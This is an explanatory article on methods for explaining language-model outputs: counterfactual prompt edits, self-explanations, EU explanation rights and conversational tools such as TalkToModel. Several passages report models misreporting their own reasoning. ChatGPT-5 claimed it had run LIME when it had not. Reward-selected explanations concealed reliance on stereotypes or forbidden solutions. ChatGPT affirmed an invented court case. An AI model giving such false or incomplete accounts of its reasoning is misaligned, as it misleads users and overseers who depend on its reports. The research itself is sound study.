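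The researchers then checked whether the explanations held for other headlines. They listed the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the prompts, and used OLMo to write articles from headlines outside the original sample. The 100 headlines with the most listed words led to right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. The words therefore predict slant, but headlines that contain them may also cover different subjects. To keep the subjects roughly the same, the researchers next replaced the listed words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". The rate fell to 31.4%, which is better evidence that the wording matters.

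That second test doesn't show whether replacing other words would have worked as well. The sentiment study included this comparison, and targeting the sentences in the explanations had a small advantage. Paraphrasing them reduced average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing any sentences. Goethals and colleagues suggest that LLMs tend to make text more positive when they rephrase it. They also note that the random choice picked a sentence from the explanation in 31.6% of cases, which would have narrowed the gap.

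Toxic output was much rarer. OLMo produced it in 0.6% of runs on the first 1,000 prompts in the dataset, but the rate varied widely between prompts. One prompt led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with Llama but only three with OLMo, so an explanation for one model may not apply to another.

Goethals and colleagues also tried using the explanations for red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a system misbehave. They had GPT-4o mini write new prompts, each using five random words. When the words came from explanations, OLMo's output was toxic 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% when they came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts. The results varied too widely, with standard deviations of about 15 points, for 100 samples of each kind to establish a difference of 0.7 points.

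### Comparing two answers directly

A classifier requires the developer to choose a characteristic in advance, which doesn't suit a user who wants to know why the model gave one answer and not another. In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) instead look for a small edit to the prompt that produces a response that contradicts the original or is less helpful. In one of their examples, a user asked about right-wing conservatism and Llama replied that political trends are complex. When the edited prompt asked about conservatism in general, Llama gave the opposite answer. The two prompts and their responses together form the explanation.

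For an original prompt $x_0$, the search looks for an edited prompt $x$ that solves

$$\min_x f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\bigl(x_0, y_0, y\bigr) \ge \delta$$

Here $y_0$ and $y$ are the model's responses to the two prompts, $f$ counts the edits, and $g$ measures how the responses differ. The user chooses $g$ and the required score $\delta$. Luss and colleagues measure contradiction with a model that estimates whether one statement contradicts another, and helpfulness with a model that predicts which of two responses is more helpful.

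CELL also handles removed text differently, by masking a few consecutive words and having a second language model fill the gap. The edited prompt usually reads more naturally than one with underscores, but the replacement words also affect the answer. When "worst part of the job" becomes "most important part of the job", the new answer depends on adding "most important" as well as removing "worst".

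Luss and colleagues offer two search algorithms. The one for short prompts, m-CELL, splits the prompt into $n$ pieces, rewrites each in turn and scores the resulting responses. If none scores high enough, it keeps the best edit and repeats the process on the other $n-1$ pieces. A search that finds nothing runs the model $n(n+1)/2$ times, which is 210 times for a prompt of 20 pieces and 80,200 times for a document of 400.

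CELL, the version for long prompts, works within a fixed budget of runs. It starts from several edited prompts, some made from the original and some by further editing earlier attempts. It tries a few more edits on each, keeps the best-scoring results as new starting points, and then tries more edits on fewer of them. This concentrates the runs on promising edits without committing the search to the first good one. On news articles, the number of runs levelled off as the documents got longer.

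Luss and colleagues tested both algorithms on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of moral questions. Depending on its settings, CELL found a less helpful response for 88% to 95% of prompts and a contradictory one for 58% to 79%. The edits changed 16% to 32% of the words on average, enough that a reader may struggle to see which part of an edit made the difference.

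The researchers also asked the 8B model to edit the prompts itself, changing as little as possible to bring about a contradictory response. Its edits succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. CELL had an advantage because it could try many edits and keep one that scored as a contradiction, while the model wrote only one. Still, the low success rate is a reason to check any counterfactual that a model writes about itself.

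CELL can explain a reply in a conversation by editing earlier turns. In one example, a user reported that a roommate was harming themself, and the assistant treated the situation as an emergency. When CELL changed the assistant's previous message, the next reply was less urgent, so the reply had depended partly on what the assistant itself had said earlier.

CELL takes only one response from each edited prompt, so it doesn't solve the problem of randomness. If the model sometimes contradicts itself on the original prompt, CELL may attribute a contradiction to an edit when rerunning the original prompt would also have produced one. This becomes more likely as CELL tries more edits. Running the original prompt and the final edited prompt many times each, as Goethals and colleagues do, would show whether the edit made a contradiction more likely.

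### Weak points in the explanations

A prompt-counterfactual explanation describes the LLM and the classifier together. Suppose the classifier detects a share $s$ of the outputs that have the characteristic and wrongly flags a share $r$ of those that don't. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate is $sp + r(1-p)$. If $s$ and $r$ are the same before and after masking, the classifier's errors only make the effect look smaller. With $s$ at 90% and $r$ at 10%, a true fall of 26 percentage points would be measured as about 21.

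Errors that depend on the masked words are more serious. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat the name "Netanyahu" as a sign of right-leaning text. Masking the name in a headline would make it rarer in the articles, and the measured slant would fall even if the articles' opinions stayed the same. Replacing the name with "Israeli prime minister" could have the same effect, so part of the fall in the synonym test might come from the classifier's error. Goethals and colleagues assume a good enough classifier exists. Having people label a sample of the articles would test that assumption.

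Underscores create a different problem. People seldom send prompts with words blanked out, so the model may treat the text as a form to fill in or a censored document. Goethals and colleagues got similar results with the models' own masking tokens, but those also leave a visible gap. Comparing several replacements for the same phrase would be more informative. If the refusal rate falls when the bank masks "after eight months out of work" but not when it deletes the phrase, the blank is more likely to have caused the drop than the missing words.

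There may also be many valid explanations. Goethals and colleagues stopped the search after five per prompt, and with Llama the search reached that limit on every prompt in the toxicity study. Each explanation was minimal, but that doesn't make it the most important reason. A bank with five explanations could show an applicant the one least awkward for the bank. Searching for every explanation is rarely practical. For an 800-word prompt with 100 runs per version, testing single words would take 80,000 runs, and testing every pair would take about 32 million.

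Sometimes the search finds no counterfactual. If a model produces right-leaning text whatever the headline, no change to the headline will remove the slant. Goethals and colleagues point out that this result is still informative, because it suggests that the cause lies in the model and not in the prompt. A search that ran out of time would also return nothing, so a developer needs to know why it stopped.

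### The right to an explanation in EU law

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, whether or not a good method for producing one exists. Under the AI Act's *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment, education and credit scoring, but not those for critical infrastructure.

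Goethals and colleagues presume that explaining the system's role includes explaining why it produced an undesirable output for the affected person. This reading is reasonable, but Article 86 doesn't mention counterfactuals. The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to requiring them in the Austrian credit case, decided under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for such decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an opinion that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

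Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but some of the rules it depends on have not taken effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. People may find the right under Article 86 hard to use until then.

Even then, under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank that keeps its existing system unchanged might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

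A bank that does owe an explanation can use both methods without access to the network's internals, because they only require running the system. In the invented example, the bank could tell the applicant that hiding the mention of unemployment reduced the refusal rate from 70% to 44%. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, and these figures would give the applicant something specific to dispute. However, the figures describe 100 test runs, while the applicant's case may have depended on a single run that a loan officer then read. The bank would also have to explain what the officer did with the recommendation, which changing the prompt cannot reveal.

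## Asking the model to explain itself

Attribution and counterfactual search both run the model many times on altered prompts. Asking the model why it gave its answer takes far less work. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of its reasons. Researchers disagree about whether users can learn anything about the model from it.

### One question, four explanations

Self-explanations come in several forms. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates some of them with a model that reads the product review "The product was expensive but of high quality and very useful" and predicts whether the customer will buy. The table adapts the paper's examples and adds an example of a reason given after the answer.

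| Form | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Reason after the answer | Yes. This customer thinks the quality justifies the price. |
| Chain of thought before the answer | "Expensive" is a bad sign, but "high quality" and "very useful" are good signs and outweigh it. Yes. |
| Ranked list of important words | Yes. (1) useful, (2) quality, (3) expensive. |
| Counterfactual | Yes. If the review had called the product "expensive and not very useful", the answer would have been no. |

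Some of these explanations are easier to check than others. A developer can delete "useful" or run the model on the edited review and see whether the answer changes. With a chain of thought, the developer can cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake. The developer can't test a reason written after the answer in this way, and "the quality justifies the price" is too vague for anyone to predict from it what the model would do with most other reviews.

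### Why the order matters

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the answer and $z$ the explanation. A model that answers first produces the pair with probability

$$p(y \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y)$$

and a model that explains first produces it with probability

$$p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the name "predict-then-explain" for when a model answers before explaining, and "explain-then-predict" for when it explains first. When the answer comes first, nothing in the explanation can have caused it. The explanation may still be correct, but only if the model has some other way to identify what caused the answer.

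When the explanation comes first, the answer depends on $z$, so the written reasoning can be part of the cause. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, therefore consider a chain of thought generally more faithful than a reason added afterwards, though they note that its fidelity varies. A chain of thought can still leave out causes. In the experiment by Turpin and others, the models reasoned before answering but didn't mention the pattern of (A) answers.

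Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT labeled 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It was right 92% of the time when asked only for a label, 88% when asked for a label and then a score for the importance of every word, and 85% when asked for the scores first. These differences could be due to chance. But if the fall from 92% to 88% is real, the prompt must have caused it, because ChatGPT chose the label before writing any scores.

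Huang and colleagues therefore treat a model with a different prompt as a different model. This matters to a bank that normally asks an LLM for a recommendation alone and adds "explain your answer" only when an applicant complains. If the bank reruns the application with the longer prompt, it gets an explanation of the new recommendation, which may differ from the one the applicant received. Asking for the explanation in a follow-up message at least leaves the original recommendation unchanged.

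### What a list of words can't express

Suppose an LLM recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's payslip is dated March and the company named on it closed the previous year. An attribution method could highlight the company's name and the date, but it couldn't express the reason, which is that the date conflicts with a fact that appears nowhere in the application. A written explanation can state that conflict. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) makes the same distinction between free-form reasons, which can fill in commonsense knowledge, and extractive ones, which only highlight parts of the input. A written explanation can also give a missing document as the reason, which attribution can't do because it scores only text that is present.

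Singh and colleagues make a broad case for natural-language explanation. Users can ask about what puzzles them, such as "Why didn't you answer with (A)?", and follow up if the reply is unclear. The same model can explain a decision to an applicant in one sentence and to an auditor in two pages. In interviews that Singh and colleagues cite, decision-makers, including doctors and policymakers, strongly preferred interactive explanations, especially dialogues in ordinary language.

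Self-explanation also needs no access to the model's weights and takes little extra computation. To explain one sentence with LIME, Huang and colleagues had to run ChatGPT on an average of 183 altered copies, which took about 20 minutes, whereas ChatGPT gave its own scores along with its answer.

Some evidence suggests that self-explanations can also pick out the right words. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open models to select the words behind their decisions in tasks such as detecting forced labour and checking claims. The selections were faithful subsets of the text, while attribution methods tended to stress structural and formatting tokens. However, Singh and colleagues consider hallucinated explanations the main problem with the approach.

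### ChatGPT's scores for its own words

Huang and colleagues carried out an early comparison of self-explanations with classifier methods. They asked ChatGPT to score every word in a film review from −1 to 1, and compared these scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which deletes one word at a time. ChatGPT didn't provide probabilities, so they used the confidence figure it wrote next to each label.

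They tested each method by deleting the words it ranked highest, which should lower the model's prediction a lot, and by keeping only those words, which should lower it very little.

| Method | Fall after deleting top words, scores first | Same, label first | Fall after keeping only top words, scores first | Same, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
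| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, yet none clearly performed best. On these results, ChatGPT's scores seem able to replace LIME's with less computation, but Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may have been unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods were mediocre and a much better explanation exists.

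Their data give good reason to doubt the tests. ChatGPT's confidence figures were round numbers that rarely changed. In the set-up with scores first, deleting a single word did not change the figure for 83% of words. One review praised "one of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". After the researchers deleted "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure", the prediction fell only from 0.90 to 0.80. A test that depends on changes in such a figure can't rank explanations very precisely.

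The scores also seemed unlike measurements. The average sentence had 18 words, but when ChatGPT gave the scores first, it used fewer than three different values per sentence. When the researchers put worked examples with finer scores in the prompt, ChatGPT copied the scores. One example scored "great" at 0.825, and ChatGPT gave "great" the same score in a new review. Huang and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to imitate explanations people had given it instead of reporting its own reasoning.

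Newer models and a better test give a clearer result that is worse for self-explanation. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as the same camera on two shopping sites. They then removed the fields that each explanation ranked as most important and measured how accurate the model remained. The score is the area under the resulting accuracy curve, so a lower score means that removing those fields reduced accuracy faster. Self-explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32, while methods that test altered inputs scored below 0.1.

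The models' explanations of the same answer also conflicted with each other. Teofili and colleagues asked each model for both word scores and a counterfactual. On average, at most 5% of the words a model changed in its counterfactual were among those it had ranked most important. Claude's scores were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when a user most needs a good explanation. Ten worked examples in the prompt removed most of this gap. The other two models showed little such gap.

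The researchers then asked the models how they had calculated the scores. ChatGPT-5 most often replied that it had run LIME, and gave the formula. It had not run LIME, and some of its replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run the full method. Llama's account changed from one record to the next.

Teofili and colleagues still found a use for the LLM's unreliable scores. Their hybrid method, Ellmer, uses them to pick the fields or words that probably matter and then tests only those. Its explanations were about as good as those from full testing and took as little as a tenth of the computation.

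### Counterfactuals the model writes itself

A self-written counterfactual is a definite claim about what the model would do, so a developer can check it by running the model. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. If asked what would have to be different for the prediction to change, the model might reply that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure were 110.

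This claim can fail in two ways. Suppose the model's prediction really changes at 128. The model's answer of 110 is valid, because the prediction is no longer high risk at that level, but it overstates the change the patient needs. If the model had answered 132, the patient could reach that figure and still get a prediction of high risk.

To measure both kinds of error, Mayne and colleagues needed to know each model's true boundary. They built three datasets, each with 1,600 to 1,936 cases covering every possible combination of a few facts. The models used these facts to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million or whether a patient has heart disease. Each model first answered every case, which gave its complete boundary. It then wrote a counterfactual for every case, and the researchers looked up whether it had given the edited case the opposite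 answer.

They measured how far each valid counterfactual overshot with

$$\text{excess} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_{\min})$$

where $z$ is the original case, $z'$ is the model's edited version and $z_{\min}$ is the nearest case with the opposite answer. The distance $d$ averages the change in each fact as a share of that fact's range, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Take a house with three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 3,000 square feet, and suppose that increasing its area to 4,500 square feet is enough to change the model's answer. That change is a distance of 0.04. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is 0.60. OpenAI's o3 proposed this largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price.

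When the seven models were not told to keep the edit small, they almost always wrote valid counterfactuals. All of o3's were valid, but they exceeded the smallest possible change by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals matched that minimum.

When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models overcorrected, and average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. About 40% of o3's edits were valid, and those were very close to the boundary, with an excess of 0.01 to 0.02. Exact matches rose to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any task. A user therefore gets either a much larger edit than necessary, which works, or a small one that probably won't.

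Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed counterfactuals. They reworded the income prompt in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every version, so unstable answers were not the main problem. Arithmetic was not the main problem for the stronger models either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four cases when asked.

The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model trained to write out its thinking, offers a better clue. In the 30 examples the researchers read, the reasoning contained no prediction of the model's own answer to the edited case. The model often wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another model it couldn't consult. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

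These were toy problems with two to four facts, and Mayne and colleagues expect real applications to be harder. Teofili and colleagues' results with later models are consistent with this. When they ran the edited records through the models, 63% to 81% of the self-written counterfactuals that changed whole fields changed the answer, compared with 82% to 100% for search methods. As with CELL, the search methods had an advantage because they tested their edits first.

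### Sarkar's argument that LLMs cannot explain themselves

Failures like these might disappear as models improve. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that they follow from how the models work. His argument runs as follows:

1. In explainable AI, an explanation of an output normally has a concrete connection to the process that produced it. LIME and SHAP have one, and Sarkar calls such explanations "mechanismal".
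2. When a user asks an LLM to explain its output, the program runs the LLM again, and it predicts one token after another as it would for any other request.
3. The new run has no access to the training data, parameters or activations (the network's internal numbers) involved in producing the first output.
4. The new text therefore cannot reflect that process, accurately or otherwise.

Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and explanation in one prompt doesn't help. The request may lead to a better answer, but the part that reads like an explanation still has no connection to the mechanism. He calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the output it is supposed to explain.

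His example of the harm is a case in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and that they could find it in legal databases. A faithful account of how ChatGPT wrote the citation might have warned them, but a search of those databases would have shown that the case didn't exist.

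Sarkar would agree about the search. He thinks users mostly need help deciding what to do with an output. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the neural network could get in the way. He also thinks exoplanations can prompt critical thinking by giving users arguments to weigh for or against an answer. He proposes that chatbots reply to "explain your answer" with a disclaimer that they can't explain their own behaviour, followed by arguments on both sides.

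The argument is weak because it treats the source of an explanation as decisive. LIME doesn't use training data, parameters or activations either. It only records how the output changes when the input does, and an LLM's claim that it would have answered differently without the word "useful" also describes how the output depends on the input. If such claims were reliably correct, they would be as informative as LIME's weights, wherever they came from. Mayne and colleagues show that they are often wrong, although *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help observers predict a model's behaviour.

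### What later tokens can read

Sarkar's claim that the new run has no access to the earlier activations is also too strong. In the transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, every layer computes a list of numbers for each token. Later tokens read information from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. For the token at position $t$, one attention unit computes

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s$$

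Here $v_s$ summarizes the layer's internal state at position $s$, and the weight $\alpha_{t,s}$ determines how much $v_s$ contributes to the current token's computation. When a model writes "I recommended refusal because", each new word can depend on states the network computed while reading the application and choosing "refuse".

This remains true if the user asks for the explanation in a later message. The program either saves the summaries or recomputes them by sending the whole conversation through the network again. The recomputed summaries are essentially the same, because each one depends only on the text up to that point. Access requires the same model and the same text. If the program drops the model's private reasoning from the conversation, the summaries for that reasoning are lost too.

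Sarkar is right that an LLM lacks access to some of the other information. It uses its weights but can't read them, and it can't look up its training data. It also can't see the random draw that selects its output. If "approve" and "refuse" each had a 50% chance, the program's random number determined the answer, and an explanation in terms of the applicant's income would be incomplete.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) gives evidence that models read conclusions stored at earlier positions. It traced how a model used a field in its prompt, such as an order's status. While reading the prompt, the model stored a conclusion based on the field at later punctuation marks and line breaks. For instance, it stored that it should deny a request because the order had shipped. The model read those positions when it made the decision, and the field's direct contribution was under 1%. When the model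 later explains its decision, it could in principle read the same stored conclusion, but it might not have access to the steps that led to it.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues planted a concept in a model's internal states for an earlier turn. The model reported the interference 0.3% of the time, rising to 39.9% when the prompt explained how it might detect such a change. Models can therefore access their internal states, but neither experiment shows that they do so when they explain an ordinary answer. A researcher could test this by altering the internal state that led to an answer and checking whether the explanation changed to match.

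### Training that rewards good-sounding reasons

Even a model that could read its own earlier states might not learn to report them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that LLMs learn from trillions of tokens of human writing, so their explanations sound human by default. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Agarwal and colleagues argue that RLHF trains for plausibility, because it rewards replies that seem coherent to the people judging them, and that this could conflict with faithfulness.

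Agarwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts the risk of epilepsy. Its explanation to a doctor cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, when it actually used the day of the week of the appointment. The doctor accepts the prediction because the stated reasons fit medical knowledge. But they don't think every user needs a faithful explanation. If a student asks for the value of 5!, showing that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 helps more than describing how the network retrieved the number.

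In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested the effect of rewarding text alone. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose "his" or "her" in sentences about people such as a toolmaker, and told it not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. They then used a reward model, trained to score replies in place of human judges, to select the highest-scoring of up to 16 replies.

The share of stereotypical answers rose from 57% to 72%, and the model's answers came to depend much more on the stereotype. The effect of replacing the occupation with a neutral word such as "person" grew from 8 percentage points to 21. The share of explanations that acknowledged the occupation rose only from 23% to 30%, so the explanations reflected only part of the change.

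A task with maths problems gave a less clear result. The prompt included a worked solution that the model was instructed not to use. Choosing the best replies reduced the benefit of having the solution from 19 points to 15, but it also reduced the share of replies admitting its use from 2.7% to 1.7%. When Ferreira and colleagues trained the model on the reward model's preferences, the model relied more on the forbidden information in seven of eight comparisons, without a matching increase in how often it admitted doing so.

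*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found a similar preference with a different judge. GPT-4o scored pairs of replies from reasoning models and preferred the unfaithful one 63% to 71% of the time. Choosing the shorter reply also favoured unfaithful ones, because leaving out an influence makes a reply shorter.

Better training signals can reduce the problem. Ferreira and colleagues found fewer misleading explanations when the reward model's input showed whether removing the forbidden information changed the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models directly for disclosing what had affected their answers. It inserted either random words or phrases revealing the user's opinion into prompts, and the models learned to mention the insertions that had affected their answers.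 The skill transferred poorly between the two kinds of insertion. Llama 3.1 8B showed some transfer from random words to users' opinions but none in the other direction, and Qwen3-8B showed none in either.

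## Using a language model as the interface to explanation tools

Singh and colleagues support their case for dialogue by citing interviews with people who already used explanation tools. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who research diagnostic models and 12 policy researchers who study financial models, such as those for loan approval. All 26 had used methods like LIME and SHAP at work. Eleven said they understood the details of LIME, and none understood the details of any other method.

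Twenty-five of the practitioners interviewed disliked being unable to converse with an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. When asked what else explanations should offer, 24 brought up dialogue themselves. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them. These answers don't show whether dialogue would help them.

An LLM can hold such a conversation, but it may invent the explanation. In Teofili and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT-5 often replied that it had run LIME when it had not. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a system in which one part interprets the question, another runs an established explanation method, and a third puts the result into words. As long as the wording matches the result, the explanation has the concrete connection to the model that Sarkar found missing from LLMs' accounts of themselves.

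Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, apply the same division to planning software. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but doesn't have time for both dinner and the match. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, an LLM translates the question into a formal query. A planning algorithm works out which goals conflict, and an LLM turns the result into advice to cancel the match. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added an LLM that suggests some.

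### TalkToModel, step by step

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built one of the first full systems of this kind. It explains classifiers that work on tables of data, such as patient records or loan applications. Suppose a user asks "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" TalkToModel answers in three steps:

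1. **Parse the question.** A language model translates it into a command, `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. A grammar defines the valid commands, and the program gives zero probability to any token that would break it.
2. **Run the command.** The program selects the people over 35 and calculates which features most influenced the classifier's predictions for them.
3. **Word the result.** The program inserts the result into a prewritten template, which also states which group of people the answer covers.

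The language model in the first step is T5, a small model fine-tuned on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands for each dataset. The grammar also has commands that retrieve the previous group or operation, so a user can follow up with "What if they were twenty years older?"

In the second step, TalkToModel chooses the explanation method, as 17 of the 26 practitioners wanted. It computes feature importances with SHAP and with four settings of LIME, then tests each ranking by disturbing the features at the top:

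$$\text{Fudge}(x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability for the case $x$, and $\epsilon_n$ is a set of small random changes, one for each feature. The list $m$ contains a 1 for each feature to disturb and a 0 for the others, so the multiplication $\odot$ leaves the others unchanged. The program repeats this $N = 10{,}000$ times for the top feature, then for the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds up the scores. A ranking that puts the influential features first gets a high total, and the program uses the ranking with the highest total.

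Parsing was the weakest step. On test questions that crowd workers had reworded, T5 produced exactly the right command 76.8% of the time for diabetes data, 66.4% for criminal records and 63.5% for credit applications. When the right command had a structure missing from the training data, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%.

Slack and colleagues then compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard that offers similar explanations. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier with each tool, in random order, and could say they couldn't determine the answer.

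| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the professionals. Some of the professionals preferred to look at the data themselves.

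Nearly half of the mistakes users made with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one person's prediction. To answer these questions, users had to open the right tab, select the right person and rank the features. TalkToModel's advantage was therefore largely that it made information easier to find. The questions didn't test whether people made better decisions about patients.

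### Replacing the grammar with an LLM that calls tools

Adapting TalkToModel to new data requires updating the grammar and fine-tuning T5 again. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using an off-the-shelf LLM that can call functions, which means it can request calculations from another program. The LLM receives the user's question, the earlier conversation and a description of about 20 functions. It returns function calls and a sentence describing what it is about to do.

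For instance, a user who has just looked at case 38 asks "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The LLM should return `predict_one(id=38)` and `cfes_one(id=38)`, which searches for counterfactuals. The question doesn't mention the number 38, so the LLM has to take it from the conversation. The researchers first built the system to explain forecasts of a building's electricity use, and later adapted it to a heart disease classifier by changing configuration files.

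The best LLM that Krjutškov and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose exactly the right calls for 94% of 100 test questions, while GPT-5 mini did so for 74%. They compare the 94% with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two systems were tested on different questions about different data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, made a fairer comparison by keeping TalkToModel's data, classifier and explanation methods and replacing only the parser and templates with a small tool-calling LLM. Thirty lay users answered questions with both versions, and some of the questions needed several turns of conversation. Users got 92.1% right with the LLM and 59.0% with the original, and with the LLM they needed half as many turns for each correct answer. Since the explanation methods were the same, the improvement must have come from how the system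 interpreted questions and worded replies.

Evidence that the newer systems are better than dashboards is weaker. Three energy specialists gave 14 correct answers out of 15 using a dashboard, then 15 out of 15 using the Explainability Assistant. The difference is only one answer, and practising on the dashboard first may have helped them.

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* by Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), five people with healthcare backgrounds used a conversational assistant and a dashboard to explain heart disease predictions. When asked which feature had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the assistant, but all five using the dashboard named the most important feature across all patients instead. TalkToModel's users could also avoid this mistake by asking about one person. The three participants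 who gave interviews recommended combining the two tools, because the dashboard showed more information at once.

### Three questions about a refused loan

Suppose the lender from the first section connects its logistic regression to a system like this. The applicant who wanted $28,000 begins by asking why the lender refused. The LLM passes the applicant's reference number to the attribution function, which runs SHAP on the application. The LLM then replies that the loan amount influenced the decision most.

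The applicant then asks whether a smaller loan would have been possible. The question doesn't specify an amount, so the LLM can either ask for one or call the counterfactual function. The function replaces the amount with the average, $11,878. With that amount, the model would have approved the application. The monthly instalment still doesn't match the smaller loan, and an LLM that only puts results into words wouldn't correct this.

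Finally, the applicant asks, "And if I keep the full amount but earn more?" The LLM has to use the same application, return the amount to $28,000 and change only the income. An average income wouldn't be enough unless the applicant's credit history was also of average length. If the LLM kept the $11,878 from the previous question, the function would report an approval, and the applicant might conclude that a higher salary would secure the full loan. Because "earn more" is vague and an income far above average might be enough by itself, the reply should state which income the function tested.

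### Which model the system explains

The LLM in this exchange helped to explain a logistic regression, just as TalkToModel explained a diabetes classifier, and had no part in the refusal itself. Users can confuse the LLM with the model it explains. When Barbu and colleagues asked five participants to describe the model behind the heart disease predictions, one described the LLM they were chatting with instead of the decision tree.

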